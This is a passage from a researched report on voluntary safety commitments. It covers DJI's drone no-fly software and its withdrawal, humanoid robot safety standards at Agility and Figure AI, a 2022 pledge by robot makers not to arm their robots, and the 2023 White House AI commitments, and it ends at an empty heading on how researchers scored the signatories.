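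## DJI's no-fly software: introduced without a legal duty, withdrawn in 2025

DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker, built its voluntary rule into the product. From 2013 its software stopped its drones from flying near airports, and later near prisons, power plants and government buildings, although no regulator had told the company to block those flights. Anyone who owned a DJI drone could check the rule by trying to take off in a restricted area, whereas outsiders had trouble telling whether chemical firms that joined Responsible Care managed their plants as promised. DJI began removing the block in 2024, and research on opt-ins has few other cases of a firm publicly abandoning one.

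### How the software kept drones out

*Geofencing* means limiting what a device does when it is inside zones marked on a map. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) described DJI's version, in which the drone used its built-in GPS receiver to check its position against a map of no-fly zones. If the drone was in or near one, the app warned the pilot and the drone would not fly into the zone.

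The software's response depended on where the drone was, according to Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. A drone on the ground inside a no-fly zone would not take off. A drone in the air at the edge of a zone slowed down and hovered. If it got inside while flying, it landed by itself, and the pilot could steer it only sideways as it descended.

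DJI's map of Washington, D.C. showed no-fly zones in red and zones that required authorisation in blue. The software also enforced some of the temporary restrictions that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) imposes around events, emergencies and the movements of important people.

Some pilots have good reason to fly in restricted airspace, such as to inspect an airline's aircraft. From late 2015, users could unlock some zones themselves if DJI had verified their accounts by phone number and credit card. Those details help identify a pilot but don't show whether the pilot has permission to fly. For no-fly zones, pilots had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the request and issue an unlocking licence.

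A determined pilot could bypass DJI's software by disabling GPS. A drone received new temporary restrictions only if it connected to the internet before the flight. DJI also based its airport zones on an international aviation standard that did not always match the FAA's maps, so the software could stop a flight that the FAA allowed.

### From the White House lawn to the withdrawal

On 26 January 2015, a government employee crashed a DJI Phantom on the White House grounds. Within two days, DJI announced a software update that would block flights over Washington and near more than 10,000 airports, according to Fortune's *Drone maker disables flights over Washington DC after White House crash* (2015). Most owners could decline the update and lose only later features. A DJI spokesperson said the company was releasing it "a bit earlier", which implies that work had begun before the crash.

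That summer, drones flew close to airliners at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport on three consecutive days. Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill, which later stalled, to require geofencing in every drone sold in America. In October the FAA announced that hobbyists would have to register their drones. On 17 November DJI announced its upgrade, which added live data on temporary restrictions and the option to unlock some zones. This time DJI called the update mandatory. A rival, 3D Robotics, introduced its own geofencing the same week.

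According to DJI (2025), the withdrawal began in January 2024 in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June 2024, and the rest of the EU in January 2025. The change took effect in the United States on 13 January 2025. In November 2025, DJI extended it to all remaining markets and announced that it would close the unlocking service in early 2026 (DJI, 2025).

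### Warnings, official maps and Remote ID

DJI turned its no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones". The app alerts a pilot who approaches one, but the pilot can fly on. In the United States, the zones now follow FAA data. Pilots there no longer need DJI's permission to fly in controlled airspace, but they still need the FAA's, which an automated system can often give immediately.

DJI also pointed to *Remote ID*, a signal that a drone broadcasts to identify itself. The company told Hunterbrook Media that the US requirement to broadcast this signal took effect in early 2024 and gave the authorities the tools to enforce existing rules.

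A geofence stops a flight before it does any harm, even if nobody is watching, whereas Remote ID helps the authorities find a pilot who is breaking the rules or has already broken them. Remote ID deters only pilots who expect the authorities to check. For a beginner who doesn't know that an airport is nearby, the warning in the app is what replaces the geofence, and it works if the beginner reads and obeys it.

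Removing the geofence left even fewer safeguards on drones under 250 grams. Some identification rules do not cover them, and their owners can switch Remote ID off, as Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) pointed out. DJI's argument that Remote ID has made geofencing unnecessary therefore does not hold for its lightest models.

A drone weighing less than 250 grams can still do serious damage. A few days before DJI withdrew the software in the United States, one of its drones in this weight class hit a Canadian aircraft that was fighting the Los Angeles wildfires, damaging its wing and temporarily grounding it. The drone may not have been broadcasting Remote ID, and the FBI said it would need "investigative means" to find the pilot.

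Several reports on the withdrawal mentioned this collision, but the withdrawal could not have caused it because the American geofence was still in place. The collision was also not clearly a failure of geofencing. Hunterbrook Media reported that a temporary flight restriction covered the area, but Moore noted in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the aircraft's path that day appeared to have stayed outside the restricted airspace. If so, even a perfect geofence might not have prevented the collision.

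### Whether the block prevented incursions

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected on X, citing "substantial evidence over the years" that risk-based automatic geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety". Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* also quotes his warning that the effect could be enormous among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Adam Welsh, DJI's global policy head, replied that the earlier changes in Europe had shown "no evidence of increased risk", according to PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025).

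Neither Schulman nor DJI gave figures to support their claims. Schulman knew the system from the inside, but he had also represented DJI. DJI's claim that there was no evidence of greater risk means little unless someone had looked for it carefully. The company's first withdrawals of the software in Europe were also only a year old, so there had been little time for evidence to emerge.

Even a count of blocked flights would not show how many incursions the software prevented. Suppose, for illustration, that it blocked 1,000 flights. If 600 of the pilots had official permission and another 300 would have turned back after a warning, the software prevented 100 incursions, the benefit Schulman's case depends on, and delayed 600 lawful flights, the harm DJI's case depends on.

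DJI withdrew the software at different times in different countries. During 2024, drones in France and Germany could enter the kinds of zones that the software still blocked in EU countries that had not yet switched. Researchers could estimate the software's effect by comparing how incursions changed in the two groups, as others did for the chemical industry's audits. The comparison would be imperfect because DJI began with countries that had official digital maps, and those countries may also have enforced their rules better. Airline pilots who glimpse a drone can also rarely identify its maker. And since owners had to accept the update in their apps, some drones would have kept the old block for a while.

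### DJI's reasons

In a post three days after the American change, DJI argued that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and had not chosen to require geofencing in more than a decade. FAA spokesperson Ian Gregor confirmed to The Verge that the agency "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers" (*DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*). Welsh compared drones to Cessna aeroplanes, which do not stop their pilots from entering restricted airspace.

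DJI also argued that the block inconvenienced people who were following the law. In an interview that DroneXL (2025) summarised, Welsh said that about half of the urban area in the United States lies in controlled airspace, so even a roof inspection could need approval from the FAA and then from DJI. Wayne Baker, who works with emergency services for the company, described a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when there was no time to submit permissions. DJI had no documented case of a delay causing a death. It had employed staff around the clock to handle unlocking requests, but it said saving money was not a main reason for the change.

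The delays were real, but they justified faster unlocking, or a standing exemption for rescue teams, as much as they justified removing the block. Welsh also said that geofencing "was never going to stop a bad actor". That is probably true of a determined one, but Schulman was worried about pilots who don't know the rules.

In 2015, DJI announced that its drones would by default not take off in or fly into sensitive locations. Software that lands a drone against the pilot's wishes is enforcing a rule, so DJI's description of geofencing as "an educational - not an enforcement - tool" is hard to accept.

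### The American restrictions on DJI

While DJI was removing the block, the US government was trying to limit the company's sales, citing national security rather than unsafe flying.

In January 2025 the Department of Defense designated DJI a "Chinese military company". The designation bars the department from contracting with DJI, and a broader ban on buying its products through third parties takes effect in 2027, according to *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026). DJI sued and lost in the district court.

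On 14 August 2026 an appeals court rejected three of DJI's four arguments but accepted one. The Pentagon had concluded that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but had redacted its entire explanation from the public record. The district court may now review the classified record to decide whether it supports that conclusion. DJI stays on the list in the meantime, and the Pentagon listed it again in June 2026 for additional reasons (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*).

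The larger threat to DJI's ordinary business comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve a new drone model before it can go on sale. A defence act for 2025 gave security agencies until December of that year to review DJI. If they missed the deadline, the company would automatically be added to the FCC's Covered List of equipment considered a security risk. DroneLife reported that DJI wrote to five agencies asking them to begin the review.

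On 22 December the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its national security list. Reuters' *US adds DJI, other foreign drones to national security list* (2025) reported that the listing barred approval of new models but left existing ones on sale. The FCC later exempted some drones made outside China. DJI is also listed under the defence act, according to *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup*, so a general exemption for foreign drones would not necessarily cover it.

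DJI asked the FCC to reconsider in January 2026 and went to a federal appeals court in February. In its *Petition for Review* (2026), DJI argues that the agency exceeded its authority, ignored required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment. The FCC responded in its *Respondents’ Motion to Dismiss* that the case was premature because a bureau had issued the notice and the full commission had not yet made a final decision. The request for reconsideration was still unresolved in June, when the FCC invited comments on it until 28 August. The court case was still open in September, and DroneXL's *DJI Sets Up At Booth 903 With $1.56 Billion Stuck* puts its value to DJI at $1.56 billion.

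Imports of models already on sale could now be banned too. In July 2026 the FCC tentatively decided to ban imports of foreign drones that it considers military-grade, including those with infrared technology (*US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones*, 2026). Owners could keep flying drones they had already bought. Popa (2026) reported in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* that the proposal covers approved DJI models with thermal cameras, laser scanners or spraying systems. The FCC took comments until 2 September.

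The FCC had adopted a procedure for such bans in October 2025 (Holland & Knight, 2025). Hikvision, another Chinese manufacturer, has challenged the agency's power to withdraw existing approvals, but the judges who heard the challenge did not seem persuaded, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*. A ruling against Hikvision would make it harder for DJI to protect the models it still sells.

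### Why DJI adopted the block

DJI introduced geofencing in 2013, when drone rules were sparse and before the White House crash. DJI says it was the first manufacturer to do so, which would mean it was not copying a respected peer. It later explained that small drones were new to the airspace and that "regulators needed time to consider rules". That explanation is consistent both with preparing for regulation and with trying to limit it.

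The 2015 upgrade looks more like an attempt to pre-empt regulation, because it came amid calls for legislation. Kevin Pomfret, a lawyer who specialised in drones, told Leswing that the industry was responding to pressure from regulators and hoping they might "hold off on draconian legislation".

DJI also had less reason than most firms to worry that rivals that did nothing would share the benefit of averting a law. Its hardware featured in 71% of US government approvals for commercial drone use in 2015, so it would have kept much of that benefit itself.

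Schumer's bill is weaker evidence than it seems that DJI was trying to head off regulation. It would have required every manufacturer to provide what DJI already provided, and might have cost DJI's rivals more than DJI. The company had more to fear from tight limits on who could fly and where. It may also have hoped to avoid a registration requirement, but regulators introduced one anyway.

The legitimacy motive helps explain why DJI responded so quickly and publicly to the White House crash. A wish to impress buyers explains less, because geofencing made the drone less useful to them and a rival offered something similar within days of the November upgrade. Commercial customers may have found the feature reassuring, but when DJI later explained why it had introduced it, the company cited sparse rules and responsible flying, not demand from buyers.

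### Why DJI withdrew it

By 2024 regulators had chosen Remote ID and official maps instead of a geofencing law. That would have given DJI a reason to stop whether it had been preparing for such a law or trying to prevent one. The withdrawal therefore suggests that DJI was paying attention to regulators, but it cannot show which of the two aims DJI had.

DJI announced the American change ten days after the Department of Commerce published a notice that could lead to a ban on its drones, and some observers suspected retaliation. DJI denied this, saying it had planned the change months earlier and delayed it to make sure the update worked. The European withdrawals began a year earlier, which supports DJI's account of the policy's origin but does not explain how it chose the American date. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* called it unclear whether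 the American restrictions had played a part.

DJI may also have withdrawn the software without any wish to retaliate, because it no longer benefited from good behaviour. If officials object to a drone because of where its maker is based, preventing flights over airports will not change their minds. DJI would then have been paying staff and annoying customers for goodwill it could not obtain. The timing would be the same if DJI were retaliating and, in the United States, nearly the same if its own explanation were true. However, the change gave DJI's critics a new argument while Congress and two departments were considering its future, which is evidence against any political calculation.

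Cost is also a plausible motive, regardless of what DJI says about its importance. It would help explain why DJI extended the withdrawal to every remaining market in November 2025, because DJI could close the unlocking service only when no country needed it. The maturity of local rules is a less convincing explanation. DJI had started in Europe with countries that had suitable official maps, but when it announced the worldwide change, it set no such condition and stressed a consistent experience for pilots.

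Concern about liability could have led DJI either to keep the software or to remove it. If a company blocks some flights, people can complain that it should have blocked the one that caused an accident, whereas under "operator responsibility" the blame falls on the pilot. But if the company removes a working safeguard, an injured person can complain about the removal. DJI did not mention lawsuits in its explanations, and the timing doesn't show whether liability was a motive, because a company worried about it could have made the same change on the same day. Internal records of when and why DJI chose the American date would be better evidence of its motives than any further public statement.

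### The safety features DJI kept

In the announcement that ended the block, DJI listed other features it says it was the first to introduce, including sensors that detect nearby obstacles and approaching aircraft. A drone that detects an approaching aeroplane can help its pilot avoid a collision without blocking a lawful flight or requiring DJI staff to check permits. Once the sensor is in the drone, the feature places little burden on the company or its customers.

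Geofencing created a new problem every time it stopped someone who had permission to fly. That difference could explain why DJI withdrew geofencing and kept advertising the other feature, even if it had introduced both for the same reason.

DJI also claims to have been the first to operate Remote ID, which regulators later required. DJI ended geofencing with a software update, but it cannot remove Remote ID in the United States, except on its lightest drones, because of the FAA's rule.

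## Humanoid robot makers and standards written for other machines

Makers of humanoid robots have plenty of rules to choose from, unlike DJI, which began restricting its drones when regulators had written few rules for them. Engineers have written robot safety standards for decades, but mostly for arms bolted to a factory floor and, later, for machines on wheels. A firm that applies one of these standards to a two-legged robot has to work out which parts still make sense.

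### Who has to follow what

In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an American trade group, published the US version, R15.06, that September. The changes include clearer requirements for the controls that carry out safety functions, an updated classification of robots, and guidance on cybersecurity, according to The Robot Report's *Updated ANSI/A3 standards address industrial robot safety* (2025). Both are consensus standards, so ignoring them does not by itself break the law for an American manufacturer.

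ISO 10218 applies to robots in industrial environments. ISO (2025) excludes medical, military, underwater and service robots, among others, as well as consumer products, so the standard does not apply to makers of household humanoids. The standard covers factories, but it is still a poor fit for humanoids working there. Aaron Prather of ASTM International, another standards body, summarised an 18-month study by the engineering association IEEE that identified gaps in rules such as ISO 10218. According to Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, no current standard fully addresses the risk that a robot will lose its balance.

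In the United States, federal workplace law puts the binding duty on employers. Its General Duty Clause requires them to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards, and OSHA, which enforces the clause, treats R15.06 and ISO 10218 as the consensus standards for robots. A warehouse operator that puts an unsafe humanoid beside its staff may therefore be breaking the law even if the robot's maker is not, so the operator has good reason to demand evidence of safety before it buys.

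The EU's Machinery Regulation binds humanoid robot makers, as well as importers and distributors. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces an older directive, and adds requirements on cybersecurity and autonomous mobile machines, as INRS (2025), the French institute for workplace safety, explains. Makers can usually comply most easily by following a *harmonised standard*, a European standard under which a product is presumed to meet the legal requirements. No such standard exists yet for walking robots. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes a buyers' guide that covers five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots, none of which ISO had published when the guide was written. The same robot may also fall under different standards on a production line and in a service job.

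Makers can declare a machine compliant before its technology has matured. INRS's *Machines mobiles autonomes* (2026) warns that firms are already selling such autonomous machines, with varying degrees of built-in safety. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) write in *Embodied AI* that the overlap between the Machinery Regulation and the EU AI Act is confusing.

The table includes two further standards, ISO 13482 for service robots and ISO 25785-1, which engineers are now writing for robots that balance.

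| Rule | Whom it binds | How it fits a walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 and R15.06 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires them | Cover industrial sites but do not fully deal with balance |
| General Duty Clause | US employers | Covers recognised hazards but gives no design requirements |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers, importers and distributors, from 20 January 2027 | Applies, but no harmonised standard fully describes how a walking robot can comply |
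| ISO 13482 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Covers service robots; a new edition was awaiting publication in September 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Nobody yet | Covers balancing robots at industrial sites; still a draft |

### Why cutting the power does not make a walking robot safe

The usual last resort with a dangerous machine is to cut its power. A fixed robot arm then stops, its brakes hold the joints, and its base keeps it upright. A robot on two legs stays upright only because its computer keeps adjusting its motors, which ISO calls "actively controlled stability". Sipes (2026) points out in *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* that such a robot collapses if it loses power. A worker who presses the emergency button because a humanoid is about to hit a colleague might bring it down on that colleague.

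Agility Robotics, an American company, ran into this problem with Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. According to its *Built for the Real World*, early versions had only one safety control, a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if the two lost contact. Later versions carry the controller on board, as a separate industrial computer that can step in when the main software makes a mistake. They also have a *category 1 stop*, which keeps the motors powered until the robot comes to a controlled halt.

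Digit's onboard controller provides safety functions at "performance level d", according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). This grade comes from ISO 13849, a general standard for machine controls, and means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If 500 robots each ran for 4,000 hours a year, or 2 million hours in total, a given safety function should fail dangerously less than twice a year across the fleet. The grade measures how reliably the function works. Stopping is nearly always the right response for a fixed arm, but the grade does not measure whether it is right for a humanoid.

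Agility did not think these features were enough to protect people nearby, so every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers. The barriers make the old standards usable again, because nobody is within reach if the robot falls. But they also remove much of the reason for building a humanoid, its ability to work in spaces designed for people.

### The standard that robot makers are writing

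Agility proposed a new ISO standard for balancing robots. Melonee Wise, then its chief product officer, told Automation World that the company avoids the word "humanoid" in this work because few people could say whether a humanoid needs legs or two arms. The standard, ISO 25785-1, therefore covers any industrial mobile robot that must actively balance, including four-legged and some wheeled ones.

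Work on the ISO standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026). That would put publication in about mid-2028. By mid-2026 the draft had reached the committee review stage, and it still needed a wider vote and final approval. As of September 2026, ISO had not announced a publication date. The German standards body DIN also lists the text as a planned European standard, so it might eventually supply the harmonised standard that makers lack.

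Agility says it contributes to and leads projects in the groups writing the new standard and a related American technical report. The chipmaker NVIDIA says it also contributes, and Novanta, a component supplier, helps draft text. Humanoid Liability, an anonymous website and so a weaker source, names Boston Dynamics as another participant. The claim is plausible because the company makes both a humanoid and a four-legged robot.

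Even when finished, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It will still not cover companies such as 1X, which is developing humanoids for the home, or shops that want humanoids to serve customers. A second part, on fitting the robots into particular workplaces, will follow.

China is moving on a similar schedule. Its industry ministry has proposed creating at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028 and having more than 200 companies promote and apply them, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). A government target for adoption makes it harder to tell which firms adopted the standards voluntarily.

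### Why help to write a standard

A firm that helps to write a standard learns early what it is likely to require, and can redesign its product gradually while competitors wait for the final text. Novanta cites "early visibility into emerging market expectations and regulatory direction" as a reason for taking part. In the wider robot industry, Sipes found many vendors developing products to meet the revised ISO 10218 before it takes effect in Europe, although some newer Asian suppliers were waiting to see what happened.

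Participants can also influence the requirements. If the final text demands a controlled stop, for example, Agility will have little to change, while a rival whose robots lack one will have to redesign them. Adopting a draft early also helps, because a company whose robots already meet a proposed requirement can show the committee that it is practical. Nothing public indicates that Agility has pushed for terms that suit only itself, and the consensus procedure lets its competitors object.

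Le Fil Robotique reported that Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has asked American policymakers to favour voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks over binding regulation. That comes close to openly saying that the voluntary standards are meant to forestall law. But the company also designs its robots with the EU regulation in mind and tracks proposals in Congress, so it seems to be preparing for binding rules in Europe while arguing against them in the United States.

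The robots will probably reach the market before the standard is published. According to OODA Loop, Agility aims to sell a Digit that works near people without barriers in early 2027, more than a year before ISO 25785-1 is due. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that Agility, Boston Dynamics and 1X are all taking orders for humanoids meant to work without fences. If thousands of these robots are in use by 2028, the committee may find it hard to require something that none of them has.

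### What Agility adopted and who checked it

Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* names six standards as foundations for deploying humanoids in workplaces. ISO 12100 and its American counterpart, B11.0, cover risk assessment for any machine. ISO 13849 covers control systems, and B11.19 covers guards and other protective measures. The other two are ISO 10218 and R15.08, an American standard for industrial mobile robots. The general standards carry over to humanoids fairly easily, because a risk assessment can include falling even if the standard wasn't written with legged machines in mind. By calling these standards foundations, Agility claims less than it would by saying it was certified to every part of them.

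A private laboratory that OSHA recognises as competent to test equipment passed Digit after a field evaluation at an online retailer's fulfilment centre. Agility says such evaluations cover mechanical, electrical and interaction hazards. The result applies only to that site. Agility's description of Digit as "regulatory-approved" goes too far, because OSHA recognises the laboratory but does not approve the robot.

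The pressure came mainly from customers. Agility says that fulfilment centres like those of Amazon and the logistics company GXO require these field audits, and that its 2023 deployment at Amazon taught it a lot about industrial safety. Those customers have an employer's legal duty and bear the risk of injuries and damaged equipment when a humanoid falls. Sipes reports that the lack of safety rules and standards is one of the most commonly mentioned obstacles to large-scale sales.

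This is good evidence for the signalling motive. Agility welcomed a check by outsiders, publicised it to buyers and gave specifics. The company also argues that safety will open larger markets, first in shops and hospitals and later in homes. A competitor without a working stop would have to redesign its robot to pass the same inspection, so the check should help buyers tell careful makers from careless ones. Kowatek's *Figure AI details plan to improve humanoid robot safety in the workplace* recounts Wise's complaint in 2024 that many humanoids had no easy stop and that many companies were "not interested". She was talking about her employer's rivals, but her complaint suggests that Agility saw safety as a way to stand out.

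The next check will be less independent. NVIDIA's inspection laboratory is due to examine Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity against several standards before an outside body certifies the robot. NVIDIA also supplies the computer that Digit will use to detect people. It has the expertise to find faults but also a commercial interest in the robot's success, so the outside body's certification matters more.

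No one knows whether Agility's robots hurt fewer people than its competitors' robots do. Humanoid makers are not required to publicly report every fall or near miss, whereas American chemical plants must report their toxic releases.

### Figure AI's safety centre

The Californian company Figure AI announced a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety in late January 2025. At about the same time, its founder and chief executive, Brett Adcock, said it planned to ship 100,000 robots in four years. Robert Gruendel, a former Amazon safety engineer who led Figure's safety work, announced the center and promised "an industry bar-raising safety validation program", according to Culverhouse (2025), in *Figure AI intends to ship 100,000 humanoids by 2029*.

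Figure AI's safety centre was to test how well the robots kept their balance, detected people and found their way around, according to Digital Watch's *Figure AI tackles workplace safety for robots*. Figure had also agreed a plan with an OSHA-recognised laboratory to certify the robot's battery, electrical system and safety controls to industrial standards. The company promised to publish quarterly reports that would include failures, according to Heise's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*.

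On paper this was a more ambitious opt-in than Agility's, because Figure promised to publish tests it might fail, while Agility reported a test it had already passed. Publishing failures hurts a careless firm more, since it has more of them to report, so such a promise could work as a separating signal if the firm kept it.

### The lawsuit by Figure's head of product safety

Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reported that he sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November, claiming it had fired him for raising safety concerns. The details below are his allegations, and Figure disputes them.

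Gruendel says that when he joined in autumn 2024, Figure had no safety procedures, incident-reporting system or formal risk-assessment process. He became more worried as the company shifted its focus from factories to homes. According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, an account of the complaint, employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops.

He also says that the company's Figure 02 robot moved at "super-human speed" in tests, according to Landymore in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*. He put the force of its strikes at twenty times the pain threshold and more than twice what would fracture an adult's skull. In a separate malfunction, a robot allegedly punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

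The allegations most relevant to the safety centre concern plans that Figure made and then dropped. Gruendel says he presented a safety roadmap to investors, and that the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, drastically cut it back after the funding round closed. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) dates the $39 billion valuation from that round to September, the month Gruendel lost his job. If Gruendel's account is right, at least part of the funding must have closed before the public heard about it. He also alleges that Figure abandoned certification of the emergency stop and removed another safety feature because Edelberg disliked how it looked.

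Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and that his claims were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court. Gruendel says he had received a raise and a favourable review weeks before his dismissal, which the company attributed at the time to a change in business direction. If documents support his account, Figure will have to explain why it gave two different reasons.

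As of late November 2025, Figure had not yet responded in court, and no judge or jury had tested either account. Gruendel is seeking lost wages and damages under two sections of California's labour code and a common-law rule against dismissals that violate public policy. One of the sections creates a presumption of retaliation, which the employer can rebut, if it dismisses a worker within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, according to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

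### What the case could show about decoupling

If the allegations are true, Figure would be an unusually clear example of decoupling. Outsiders rarely see decoupling, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over dated drafts, test results and messages between executives. Successive versions of the roadmap would be especially useful because they would show which safeguards Figure dropped, when, and for what stated reason.

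A verdict alone would reveal much less, because it would depend on whether Gruendel reasonably believed he was reporting a violation and whether Figure fired him for it. He could win even if his engineering judgements turn out to be wrong, or lose because Figure fired him for poor performance, even if its robots were as dangerous as he says. A settlement might leave the safety claims untested.

Some of what he describes could also have innocent explanations. Engineers revise roadmaps when a design changes, and a company might drop certification of one stop because it is developing another. A safety programme is supposed to measure a dangerous force in a test. The important question is whether Figure then reduced the force or kept people away from the robot, as Agility did with its barriers.

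Figure may also have kept some promises and not others. In June 2025, two months before his dismissal, Gruendel publicly praised the company's "rigorous adherence to relevant consensus standards" in designing its battery. The main criticisms in the complaint are about the emergency stop, the force of the robot's movements and the company's handling of incidents. Battery safety can improve without slowing a robot down or changing how it looks to investors, so Figure may have adopted standards where they required few compromises. Alternatively, it may have been working through a long list and started with the battery.

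The promised quarterly reports are a simpler test, because anyone can see whether a company publishes them and whether they include failures. They would not settle how Figure treated Gruendel, but a missing report would be public evidence that a company had not done what it promised.

### The promise not to weaponise robots

In October 2022 the robotics companies Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and China's Unitree signed an open letter titled *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. They promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so, to review customers' plans when possible, and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk of weaponization. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

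The signatories wrote that armed robots would damage public trust in the technology. This concern fits the legitimacy motive, because one company's misuse could harm the reputation of all of them, as in the chemical industry after Bhopal. Pre-emption fits less well, at least for Boston Dynamics, which supported a 2023 Massachusetts bill to restrict weaponised robots.

No technical standard backed the letter, and the companies appointed nobody to check that they kept their word. Armed robots that look like Unitree's have since appeared. In September 2023 US Marines test-fired a rocket launcher from a robot dog that appeared to be a Unitree model. The following spring an American company, Throwflame, put a flamethrower on a similar machine and sold it to the public for $9,420. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during a military exercise with Cambodia,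 and journalists identified it as a Unitree product. Unitree has said that it does not sell to the Chinese military.

None of this proves that Unitree broke its promise. Its robots are cheap and widely available, and a buyer can attach a weapon without telling the manufacturer. Proving a breach would require knowing who sold each robot, what the seller knew about the buyer's plans, and whether Unitree helped afterwards. The letter gave nobody the right to ask for those records. It also left each company to decide when reviewing a customer's plans was possible, so Unitree could sell a robot through a distributor, never learn what the buyer wanted it for, and still say it had kept its promise.

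## The 2023 White House AI commitments: sixteen signatories scored

The robot makers who promised not to arm their machines gave nobody the right to check. AI companies made similarly unchecked promises to the White House in 2023, but researchers later searched the companies' public documents for evidence that they had kept them.

### The eight commitments

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments under three headings.

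Under safety, the companies promised to *red-team* their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to share information about risks with each other and governments. Under security, they promised to protect unreleased *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run it, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. Under trust, they promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, to report publicly what their models can and can't do, to research harms such as bias, and to develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

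Some of the commitments were specific. Red-teaming, for example, was to cover weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and physical systems, self-replication and bias. Others, such as a general commitment to "protecting children", were so vague that almost any company could claim to comply. The text set no penalties or deadlines and assigned nobody to monitor compliance. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

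### The change of scope

The July commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and three others as examples of that frontier. The American think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that this excluded every system no more capable than GPT-4. A company behind the leaders could have signed, but until it overtook them, its promises to test and report on new models would not have applied to anything it made.

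In September the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold for coverage from the industry frontier to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Suppose the industry's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and a smaller company's best scores 70. If that company releases a model that scores 80, the September text covers it but the July text does not. Neither version covers a new model weaker than the company's existing best, even if millions of people use it.

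The September text was also less demanding in places. It described companies' responsibilities as depending on their role in developing AI, and it called for red-teaming for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The maker of an image generator, for example, would not have to test whether the model could copy itself to another computer.

Eight companies signed this version, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Cohere builds language models for businesses and Stability AI builds image generators. For the other six, generative models were a sideline or an addition to an existing product. Adobe sells creative software, IBM sells software and consulting to large organisations, and Nvidia designs chips. Palantir sells data-analysis software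 to governments and companies, Salesforce sells software for managing customers, and Scale AI prepares training data and evaluates other developers' models. Apple, which mainly sells phones and computers, signed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

### Why companies signed

The government requested these promises while it was preparing binding rules. The July document described them as only a first step towards "binding obligations", and the September announcement said that an executive order was coming. Companies are therefore more likely to have signed to prepare for regulation or influence it than to prevent it. President Biden issued the order that autumn, and the White House later said that it built on the commitments. Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon vice-president, has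 described them as a foundation for the company's work with policymakers.

The legitimacy motive fits the later signatories well. They followed better-known developers into the scheme and gained public recognition as leading AI companies without accepting any inspection. Apple signed a year after its peers, while preparing to release Apple Intelligence, according to Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024). The market-signalling motive fits poorly, because a careless company could sign as easily as a careful one. Palantir and Scale AI also sell to the US government and may have wanted to please a customer, though this is an inference from their business and neither has said so.

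### How the researchers scored the companies

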